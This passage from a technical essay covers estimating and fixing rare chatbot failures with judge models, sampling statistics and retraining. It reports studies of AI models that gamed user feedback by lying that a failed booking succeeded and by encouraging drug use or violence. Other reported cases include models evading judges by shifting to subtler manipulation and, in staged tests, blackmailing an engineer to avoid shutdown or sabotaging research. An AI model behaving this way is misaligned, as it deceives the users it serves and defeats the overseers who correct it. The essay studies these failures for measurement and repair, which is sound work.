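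The same judge would do much better on a common failure such as Fabricated Facts. At 322 cases per 100,000 answers, about three-quarters of the flags would be real. The false-positive rate a team can accept therefore depends on how rare the failure is, and a judge that works well for one catalogue entry may be useless for a rarer one.

A low measured rate limits how common false positives can be. Williams and colleagues recorded unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 answers, so their judge cannot have wrongly flagged many more than 3.7 per 100,000. But we can't tell from the rate alone how many of those flagged answers were actually unsafe. They describe their rates as the outputs of fixed measurement procedures that OpenAI has validated but that may be imperfect.

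The simplest remedy is to have people read a random sample of the flagged messages. In the example, a team that checked 300 of the 1,100 flags would expect to find about 27 real failures, which would put the total among all the flags between roughly 70 and 140. The team's estimate would no longer be wrong by a factor of eleven, though it would still have to allow for failures that the judge missed.

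### Correcting for the judge's known errors

A team that knows a judge's error rates can also correct the measured rate with algebra. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the failures and a share *f* of everything else, so the total share of messages that it flags is

*m* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Moving *f* to the left-hand side gives *m* − *f* = *p* × (*r* − *f*), and therefore

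*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

With the correct error rates, the formula turns the 0.11% in the example back into the true 0.01%. If the team assumes a false-positive rate of 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected prevalence is 0.02%, twice the true value. If the team assumes 0.11%, the result falls just below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the share of positive results is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. An error in recall matters far less. Assuming 90% instead of the true 99% raises the estimate only from 0.01% to 0.011%.

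Measuring the false-positive rate this precisely requires a lot of labelling. If people label 10,000 harmless messages and the judge flags ten of them, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 percentage points either way would take about 380,000 labelled messages. Even then, the corrected prevalence could be from zero to double the true value.

Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the judge examines *n* messages, and people have labelled *n*₀ harmless messages and *n*₁ failures to measure the judge's error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

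[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *p*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁] / (*r* − *f*)².

The three terms in the square brackets represent uncertainty about the share flagged, the false-positive rate and the recall. For a rare failure, *p*² is close to zero and the recall term almost disappears, so a team gains more from labelling extra harmless messages than extra failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *r* − *f*, in the denominator, is small, meaning the judge barely distinguishes failures from harmless messages.

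The correction works much better for common failures. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge gives the label of interest to 30% of answers, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of that width is almost useless for a failure that affects one message in 10,000, so reading the flagged messages is a better use of people's time.

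Low recall makes the estimated failure rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges that check agents carrying out transactions, and measured recall of only about 20% for patterns of failure. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases with no false alarms, the formula would divide 10% by 20% and give a true rate of 50%. The paper treats corrections of this kind as rough illustrations, because the 20% refers to patterns, whereas the judge flags individual turns. In one of its datasets the judge flagged nothing, so the formula can't recover the true rate.

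Developers can use one set of judge error rates for two models only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both. If the newer model writes more convincing false answers, the judge may miss more of them, which would make that model look safer than it is.

Pinterest reports uncorrected rates until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or until the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change it needs to detect. It estimates the model's errors on items sampled the same way as the main sample, because a convenient test set may contain easier cases. False positives mostly push low rates upwards, so the company treats a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting that anything has changed, it relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts.

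### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

Even a perfect judge can find only what is in the sample. If a failure occurs at a rate θ, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent samples is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*θ).

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use samples of about 100,000 conversations and note that a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one case. At that rate, a sample contains three cases on average, so the chance of getting none is e^(−3), or about 5%. If a team finds no cases in 100,000 samples, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.003%, provided the judge would have recognised a case. If the judge recognises only half of the cases, the chance of detecting the same failure drops to 78%.

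A single case proves that a failure exists but gives little idea of its rate. One case in 100,000 samples is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard for their audit of GPT-5.4, which required each new failure to appear at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten unknown failures and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of those above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times. Dividing the 5% equally allows each failure a 0.5% chance of appearing too rarely, which keeps the total risk at or below 5% whether or not the failures are related.

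Meeting that limit takes an average of 20 cases, which gives their threshold of 0.00286%. Most of the increase over the simplest standard comes from requiring ten sightings, and relatively little from allowing for several failures:

| Standard for a sample of 700,000 | Average number of cases needed | Lowest rate covered |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, seen at least once, 5% risk | 3.0 | 0.0004% |
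| One failure, seen at least ten times, 5% risk | 15.7 | 0.0022% |
| Up to ten failures, each seen at least ten times, 5% total risk | 20.0 | 0.0029% |

Measuring how often a failure happens takes more cases than detecting it. As a rule of thumb, about 100 cases give an estimate within 20% of the true rate. Williams and colleagues recorded an 18-fold increase in extremist content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers. In a sample of about 200,000 conversations, the higher rate is about four cases, so the increase may be real but its size is very uncertain.

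These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Ten flagged messages from one person provide less evidence about everyone else than ten messages from ten people, so a team should calculate its margin of error from the number of users as well as the number of messages. Traffic changes from week to week too, and even a narrow confidence interval for one fortnight doesn't account for those changes. In Williams and colleagues' data, the frequency of the typical category varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

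### Sampling more where failures are likely

A team can find more failures for the same amount of labelling by sampling suspicious messages more heavily, but it has to correct for the oversampling when it estimates the failure rate. In stratified sampling, the team divides the traffic into groups, measures the failure rate in each and weights each rate by that group's share of traffic.

Suppose a million messages contain 100 failures, and a classifier flags 20,000 messages as suspicious, including 80 of the failures. The team can label 10,000 messages. A simple random sample of that size would contain one failure on average. If the team instead labels 5,000 flagged messages and 5,000 unflagged ones, it should find about 20 failures among the flagged ones. Each labelled message there represents four flagged messages, so the team would estimate that the flagged messages contain about 80 failures.

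The other group, the traffic that looks safe, contains the remaining 20 failures, and the team's sample will probably include none of them. If the sample does include one, that message counts as 196 failures and raises the estimated total from 80 to 276. If it includes none, the group could still contain nearly 600 failures at 95% confidence. The method provides plenty of examples to study, but the accuracy of the estimated total is limited by the sample from this group.

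Pinterest gives every item its own chance of selection, based on its number of views and a risk score from another model. If each message counts equally, the corresponding estimate for a chatbot is

Σ(*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*) / Σ(1 / *πᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is proportional to the message's chance of selection. A message that was ten times as likely to enter the sample therefore counts a tenth as much. Every message must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will ignore part of the traffic.

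In a year of daily use, this method raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. When Dobi and colleagues simulated worse risk scores, the estimates stayed accurate to within 0.3%, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. Favouring risky items too strongly also widened the intervals, because a few items with a low chance of selection then dominated the estimate. At the most extreme setting, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the recommended one.

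Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling in future to find rarer failures. OpenAI has also described LASER, a system that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations worth evaluating. Conversations selected this way can show what goes wrong, but a team can calculate a failure rate from them only if it knows how likely each was to be selected.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

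Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

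Generating 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version that misbehaves more often, generate answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For *k* answers *x*₁, …, *xₖ* to one prompt, the estimate is

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*) / *Q*(*xᵢ*),

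where *h* is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, *P* is the answer's probability under the original model and *Q* its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

The estimates broadly matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and false statements on small sets of leading questions. It requires access to the model's weights, so the developer can use it but most outsiders cannot. It also relies on a judge to recognise harm, so it cannot correct for failures that the judge misses.

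A precise estimate for one prompt may not be a good guide to the rate for another, even one with a similar meaning. When another model rephrased the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of harm sometimes changed greatly. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when the question asked about "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". To estimate a rate for real use, a developer would have to repeat the calculation on a representative sample of users' prompts, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work.

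Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between prompts. For each test prompt they measure the probability that the model misbehaves, and then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that for large *n*

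−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *a* + *b* × log *n*.

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of causing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Extending the line predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has at least a 2% chance, although the test included no prompt that dangerous.

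Tests of the forecasts used Claude models and automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than checking whole answers but misses other ways of giving the same information.

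The main assumption is that the test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. This may hold for ordinary conversations over a few weeks, but people who want dangerous information change their approach when one fails. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a forecast also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasting from thousands of prompts to billions would go far beyond that. Such a forecast could help a developer decide what to investigate, but it would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

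*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative for models that researchers can reach only through prompts. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of long answers are very long, and 10% of very long answers are extremely long, then an extremely long answer has a probability of 0.1%. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models produced excessively long output. But it generates its prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use.

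### Deciding which failures matter most

If a team prioritized the 20 categories that OpenAI tracks by their frequency in GPT-5.4's traffic, Fabricated Facts would come first. Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide would come nineteenth, below categories such as false promises of background work.

A better ranking starts with the number of people harmed, which is the number who encounter a failure multiplied by the chance that it harms them. The figures below are invented, but they show how the order can reverse:

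| Failure | People who encounter it each week | Chance of harm | People harmed each week | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated offers to do the next step | 40 million | 50% | 20 million | Annoyance |
| Code that deletes the wrong data | 20,000 | 25% | 5,000 | Lost work |
| Unsafe answer about suicide | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | Injury or death |

Sorting failures by severity first means the team doesn't have to decide how many lost spreadsheets are as bad as a death, as a single score would require. Within each severity level, the team can compare the number of people harmed instead of the raw frequency. The chance of harm is usually the least reliable figure because logs rarely show what people did after a conversation, but writing it down at least lets others challenge it.

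Small percentages can still represent many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They counted conversations, so the number of people is unknown. It could be much lower than 76,000 if the same people return every day, but each of them would then face the risk repeatedly.

A team should rank the most severe failures by the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. A failure that never appears in 100,000 messages could still have a rate of 0.003%, which would mean 30,000 cases a day on a service with a billion daily messages.

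Rates across all traffic can also hide failures that severely affect a small group. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a failure that occurs only in those messages would have a rate of at most about 0.01% across all traffic, even if the model failed every time. The catalogue should therefore give the failure rate within the relevant situation beside the rate across all traffic.

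## Training the next model on what was found

The catalogue entry for the Excel macro identifies a behaviour to change but not how to change it. A developer could find and remove any reward that favours code without a backup. It could add a rule about destructive requests to the document that governs its models' behaviour, or pay programmers to write good answers to ambiguous requests. It could also generate thousands of artificial requests that can be read as either mild or destructive, or train on the conversations in which users lost data. Developers often combine these methods. Which ones work depends mostly on why the model fails, and a catalogue may contain only a guess about that.

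### Repairing a faulty reward

If training rewards a failure, good examples have to counteract that reward. It therefore makes sense to check the rewards and training tasks first, especially when a failure appears with a new model or mostly affects one feature.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless case to its source. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and usage data linked it to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word came up nearly 80 times as often per response as elsewhere.

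OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI had applied this reward only alongside the Nerdy instructions, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. One likely reason is that developers reuse a model's answers as examples in later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

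Removing the reward was therefore not enough, so OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added a standing instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. A developer that traces a dangerous failure after the next model has started training has to choose between delaying that model and relying on a similar stopgap.

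Mentions of goblins are easy to trace because a program can search for the word. To trace sycophancy the same way, a team would need a judge to label the training answers, and any mistakes by the judge would affect the diagnosis. A repaired failure can return, so it needs a permanent test. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI tested for calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation, both of which it had found in GPT-5.1.

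### Users' approval as a reward

The reward based on users' ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025 was harder to recognise as faulty, because those ratings contain real information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a model can learn to win approval by pleasing people as well as by helping them.

The developer decides how much weight each reward signal gets. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer is

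*R* = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *r*ₙ,

where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is its weight. Suppose the existing signals favour a frank answer over a flattering one by 10 points. A new signal that favours flattery by 6 points leaves the frank answer ahead, and so does a different one that favours it by 5. If the developer adds both, the flattering answer wins by a point. The numbers are invented, but this is how changes that look harmless alone can produce a sycophantic model together, as OpenAI thinks happened with the update. Memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect.

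Timing adds to the problem because people can rate an answer as soon as it appears, long before they see the consequences of following it. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured the new model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that training had rewarded. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not asked its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about the model's tone. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used the tests it had for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. The company later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to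 let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative.

OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't compare versions of the model trained with and without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested the mechanism in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, over several rounds on ratings from other language models playing users.

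One simulated task was to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of the users in these conversations reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

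The researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble, and real users may give better feedback than simulated ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real product. It does show that bad feedback from a small minority is enough to cause it, and that a developer looking at averages could easily miss it.

### Revising the rules and writing ideal answers

Some failures persist because nobody has decided what the model should do instead. In those cases, a developer can revise its written rules for the model and have experts write good answers. OpenAI did both for the update described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which covered severe mental health symptoms, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

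OpenAI describes a five-step process. It maps the possible harms, measures them using tests, real conversations and user research, and checks its definitions with outside specialists. It then retrains the model and changes the product, and measures again to decide what still needs work. The definitions go into detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that describe the features of a sensitive conversation and good and bad ways to respond. OpenAI uses these guides to train the model and track its behaviour.

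OpenAI also made several existing goals more explicit in the Model Spec: models should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. These rules affect a model only when they are applied in training, for instance by the people who write example answers or the judge models that score new ones. Anthropic uses a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and has final authority over its other training guidance.

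More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to OpenAI's work. Some wrote ideal responses, while others rated answers or advised on the approach. In one example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply treats the fear seriously, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and find help. The model might have agreed with the user if given a general instruction to be supportive, or sounded dismissive if instructed to correct false beliefs.

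Clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, and how much depends on how often they rated responses undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. At 74% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.48 if they rated half of the responses undesirable, but only 0.19 if they rated a fifth undesirable. One clinician's ideal answer may therefore be undesirable to a colleague, and a developer that trains on it is choosing one professional opinion over another.

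OpenAI reported these improvements:

| Area | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in live traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses to difficult conversations as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% |

The figures for live traffic count responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guides, so they include minor faults as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% of the relevant conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. The two columns also use different baselines, conversations and judges, so the gap between them is little evidence of which measure is more accurate.

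Retraining may not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the improvement for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards. The clinicians' ratings are useful evidence because they come from people rather than an automated judge, but some members of the same network had helped define and write the behaviour that OpenAI was aiming for.

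Written answers also go out of date. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways this happens. Old answers may come from a weaker model and pass on its limitations, or they may follow standards that the developer has since changed. The paper instead proposes generating a fresh answer to a plain question and using it as the target when the same question comes with pressure, such as a user saying they like a wrong option. This suits failures in which the model behaves well until something triggers the fault. It would not help with the Excel macro if the model never made backups.

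### Building scenarios from the trigger

Writing every answer by hand is slow, and users are especially unlikely to want their conversations about suicide or a failing marriage in a training set. A developer can instead identify what triggers the failure in real conversations and generate new conversations with the same trigger.

WildTeaming, a 2024 project, did this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its researchers collected tactics from real chats and used them to write new prompts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, which combines harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and a disguised form. The harmless requests are needed because a model trained only on disguised attacks may learn to refuse anything that resembles one. For the Excel failure, the equivalent of these harmless requests would be clear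 requests to delete something, which the model should simply carry out.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) used a similar approach to build a test. Reviewers read failed conversations with identifying details removed and summarised the recurring causes as six mechanisms. The test tasks were built around these mechanisms and contain no text from users.

Anthropic has carried this approach through from usage data to released models. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. Anthropic sorted these into nine subjects, including health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

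A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic focused on relationships because they accounted for the most cases. They made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude would agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest. Sharma and colleagues had also found that relationship conversations were risky.

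Anthropic then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Across subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under pressure, particularly when it has only one side of the story.

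Pushback alone can't explain why sycophancy was so much more common in conversations about relationships. If pushback raised the rate by 9 percentage points everywhere, then its presence in 21% of conversations instead of 15% would add only about half a point (0.06 × 9). The rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall figure, so one-sided accounts may well matter more. Some of the link between pushback and sycophancy may also come from the definition of sycophancy, since Claude can abandon a position under challenge only if somebody challenges it.

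Anthropic identified several patterns that tended to produce sycophancy, including users who criticised Claude's first assessment and users who supplied a lot of one-sided detail. It built artificial relationship conversations from these patterns and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate instance of Claude graded how well the responses followed the constitution. Comparing two responses to the same scenario helps because the scenario is equally difficult for both, and the grader only has to notice which response handles it better.

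Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Users had sent these in with the feedback button. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so the earlier replies make it harder for the model to stop being sycophantic. Anthropic had previously run the same kind of test on conversations about mental health and self-harm.

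On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also improved, and both models did better across the other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

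Anthropic acknowledges that it has no counterfactual, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. Many other things changed between the models, and isolating the data's effect would require training a second copy of Opus 4.7 in the same way but without the relationship scenarios. The cause of the improvement in other subjects is also unclear. The effect of the relationship training may have carried over, or something else in the training may have reduced sycophancy generally. The test used conversations in which earlier models had failed, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use.

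### How far a repair spreads

Anthropic has run the missing kind of comparison for a different problem. In staged tests, some of its models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy behaved this way. The failures came from tests, not users, but the experiment shows what can happen when developers train a model on scenarios that closely resemble a known failure.

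The original model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The team generated about 10,000 conversations in which Claude resisted similar temptations and trained the model on them, but the rate fell only to 15%. When Claude also discussed its ethical reasons while resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data. On a broader automated assessment, however, the models trained on staged temptations did worse than one trained on quite different conversations.

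In those conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of this material gave the same result as training on 85 million tokens of staged temptations. The most important step in preparing the material was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

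Training on near-copies of a test can therefore make its results misleading, because it lowers the measured failure rate without fixing the broader problem. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, but they object to it when the failure is a symptom of something wider. A developer repairing the Excel failure could write training examples about deleted emails, overwritten photographs and cancelled bookings, with answers that explain why irreversible actions need more care. It could then test the model on spreadsheets, which the training left out.

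Related behaviours don't always improve together. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether a less sycophantic model would be better at refusing harmful requests, as it plausibly might be, since both involve disappointing the user. The study altered a feature of a model's internal activity during training, then removed the alteration and measured both behaviours. The model became either more sycophantic or less sycophantic on 400 prompts, depending on the direction of the alteration, but its refusal of 296 clearly harmful requests did not consistently change with its sycophancy. A catalogue should therefore have a separate test for each entry, even when two entries appear to share a cause.

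### Training on the conversations themselves

Artificial scenarios may leave out whatever made a real conversation go wrong. With users' permission, the developer can train on the real conversation, which is most attractive for common failures that depend on messy context. Somebody still has to decide which conversations contain a failure and supply a better answer than the one in the log.

Feedback buttons don't provide enough of these decisions, because only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, according to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Users' follow-up messages provide more. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 of them from WildChat and found that 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error. Corrections are more common in long conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which also used WildChat, found that 83% of users'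 messages after the fifth turn were new attempts at the same request with some kind of feedback, a broader category that includes added clarification.

These reactions are unreliable guides to safety. *WildReward* found users complaining about correct refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Rewarding the answers users praised and penalising the ones they criticised would therefore weaken the model's refusals.

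Liu, Zhang and Choi also ran a controlled experiment on whether failures make better training material than ordinary conversations. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had apparently complained and 20,000 chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for both sets, and the researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. They did this with chats from each of two public collections, which gave four comparisons.

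On MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, the complaint conversations scored higher than random ones for Vicuna and lower for Mistral. On WildBench, a set of harder questions from real users, the random conversations scored higher in all four comparisons, though two of the differences were tiny. When GPT-4o-mini could read the complaint before writing its new answer, the results beat random conversations in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but were much worse on WildBench. Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench with WildChat complaints and 56.2 with random WildChat conversations. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model less careful with detailed instructions.

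The selection was noisy, which may have hidden a benefit. In conversations the researchers labelled in full, their classifier detected feedback with 61% precision and 36% recall, so many of the supposed complaints may not have been complaints. Most of the improvement over the original models also came from copying a stronger model, which happened with both sets.

Wang and colleagues obtained better results by using the bad answers too. Their method pairs the reply that a user disliked with a new reply, which the model writes after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. It then minimises a standard loss for training on pairs,

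−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻))]).

Here *y*⁺ is the new reply and *y*⁻ is the disliked one. π is a reply's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen reference copy. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the margin between the replies. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the copy to give the new reply and less likely to give the disliked one.

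A comparison method also used the complaint to write the better reply but had the model generate the worse one. Both methods used about 4,000 examples. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 on WildBench before training. After two rounds, it scored 51.1 with the real bad replies and 48.9 with generated ones. A larger model scored 57.6 with the real replies and 56.6 with generated ones. On AlpacaEval2, another test of general helpfulness, the larger model's length-corrected score was lower with the real replies (43.5) than with generated ones (47.3).

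Both experiments measured helpfulness, so they offer little guidance on dangerous failures. Experiments on safety training suggest that hard cases are valuable, although those experiments did not use failures from real chats. In *DataRx* (2026), three models were less vulnerable to harmful prompts after training on hard safety examples than after training on easy ones. Mixing in random examples gave inconsistent results. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that correcting a model's unsafe answers and training on the corrected versions worked better than discarding the unsafe answers.

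A developer could test the value of its catalogue directly by training one copy of a model on examples from an entry and another on the same number of random conversations, with answers from the same source. It would then compare how often each copy fails on new conversations of the type the entry describes, and check both for new faults.

### Training against the judge

Once a judge can detect a failure, the easiest way to reduce it is to use the judge's score as a reward. But the model then learns to avoid whatever the judge flags, which may differ from the failure itself.

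Suppose a model fails 100 times in every 100,000 answers and the judge catches 80 of these failures. Training then eliminates 72 of the 80 failures the judge can recognise and none of the 20 it misses. The judge now finds 8, a fall of 90%, but 28 remain, so the real fall is 72%. The judge's recall has dropped from 80% to 29%, so if the team corrected the new count with the old recall, it would estimate only 10 failures. If a quarter of the 72 failures had become too subtle for the judge to catch instead of disappearing, 46 would remain, and the measured fall would still be 90%.

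In a simulation by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, filtering the training data changed the form of the failures. They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying that it had bought a ticket, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This behaviour was harder for a judge to recognise. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to be harmful even from the borderline cases that the judge had allowed through.

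General safety examples didn't solve the problem either. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, the model's scores on safety tests improved but its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly changed. The model's written reasoning didn't reliably expose the fault either. Although the researchers had not trained the model on its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a judge persuaded by these explanations would miss the harm.

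A capable model might go further and work out what its grader rewards. OpenAI has designed a test for this in which researchers train a model on artificial documents so that it believes the grader rewards a certain choice, such as one style of code. If the model starts writing in that style, it may be trying to get a high score from the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style. To distinguish the two, the researchers create situations in which the user or OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and observe whose preference the model follows.

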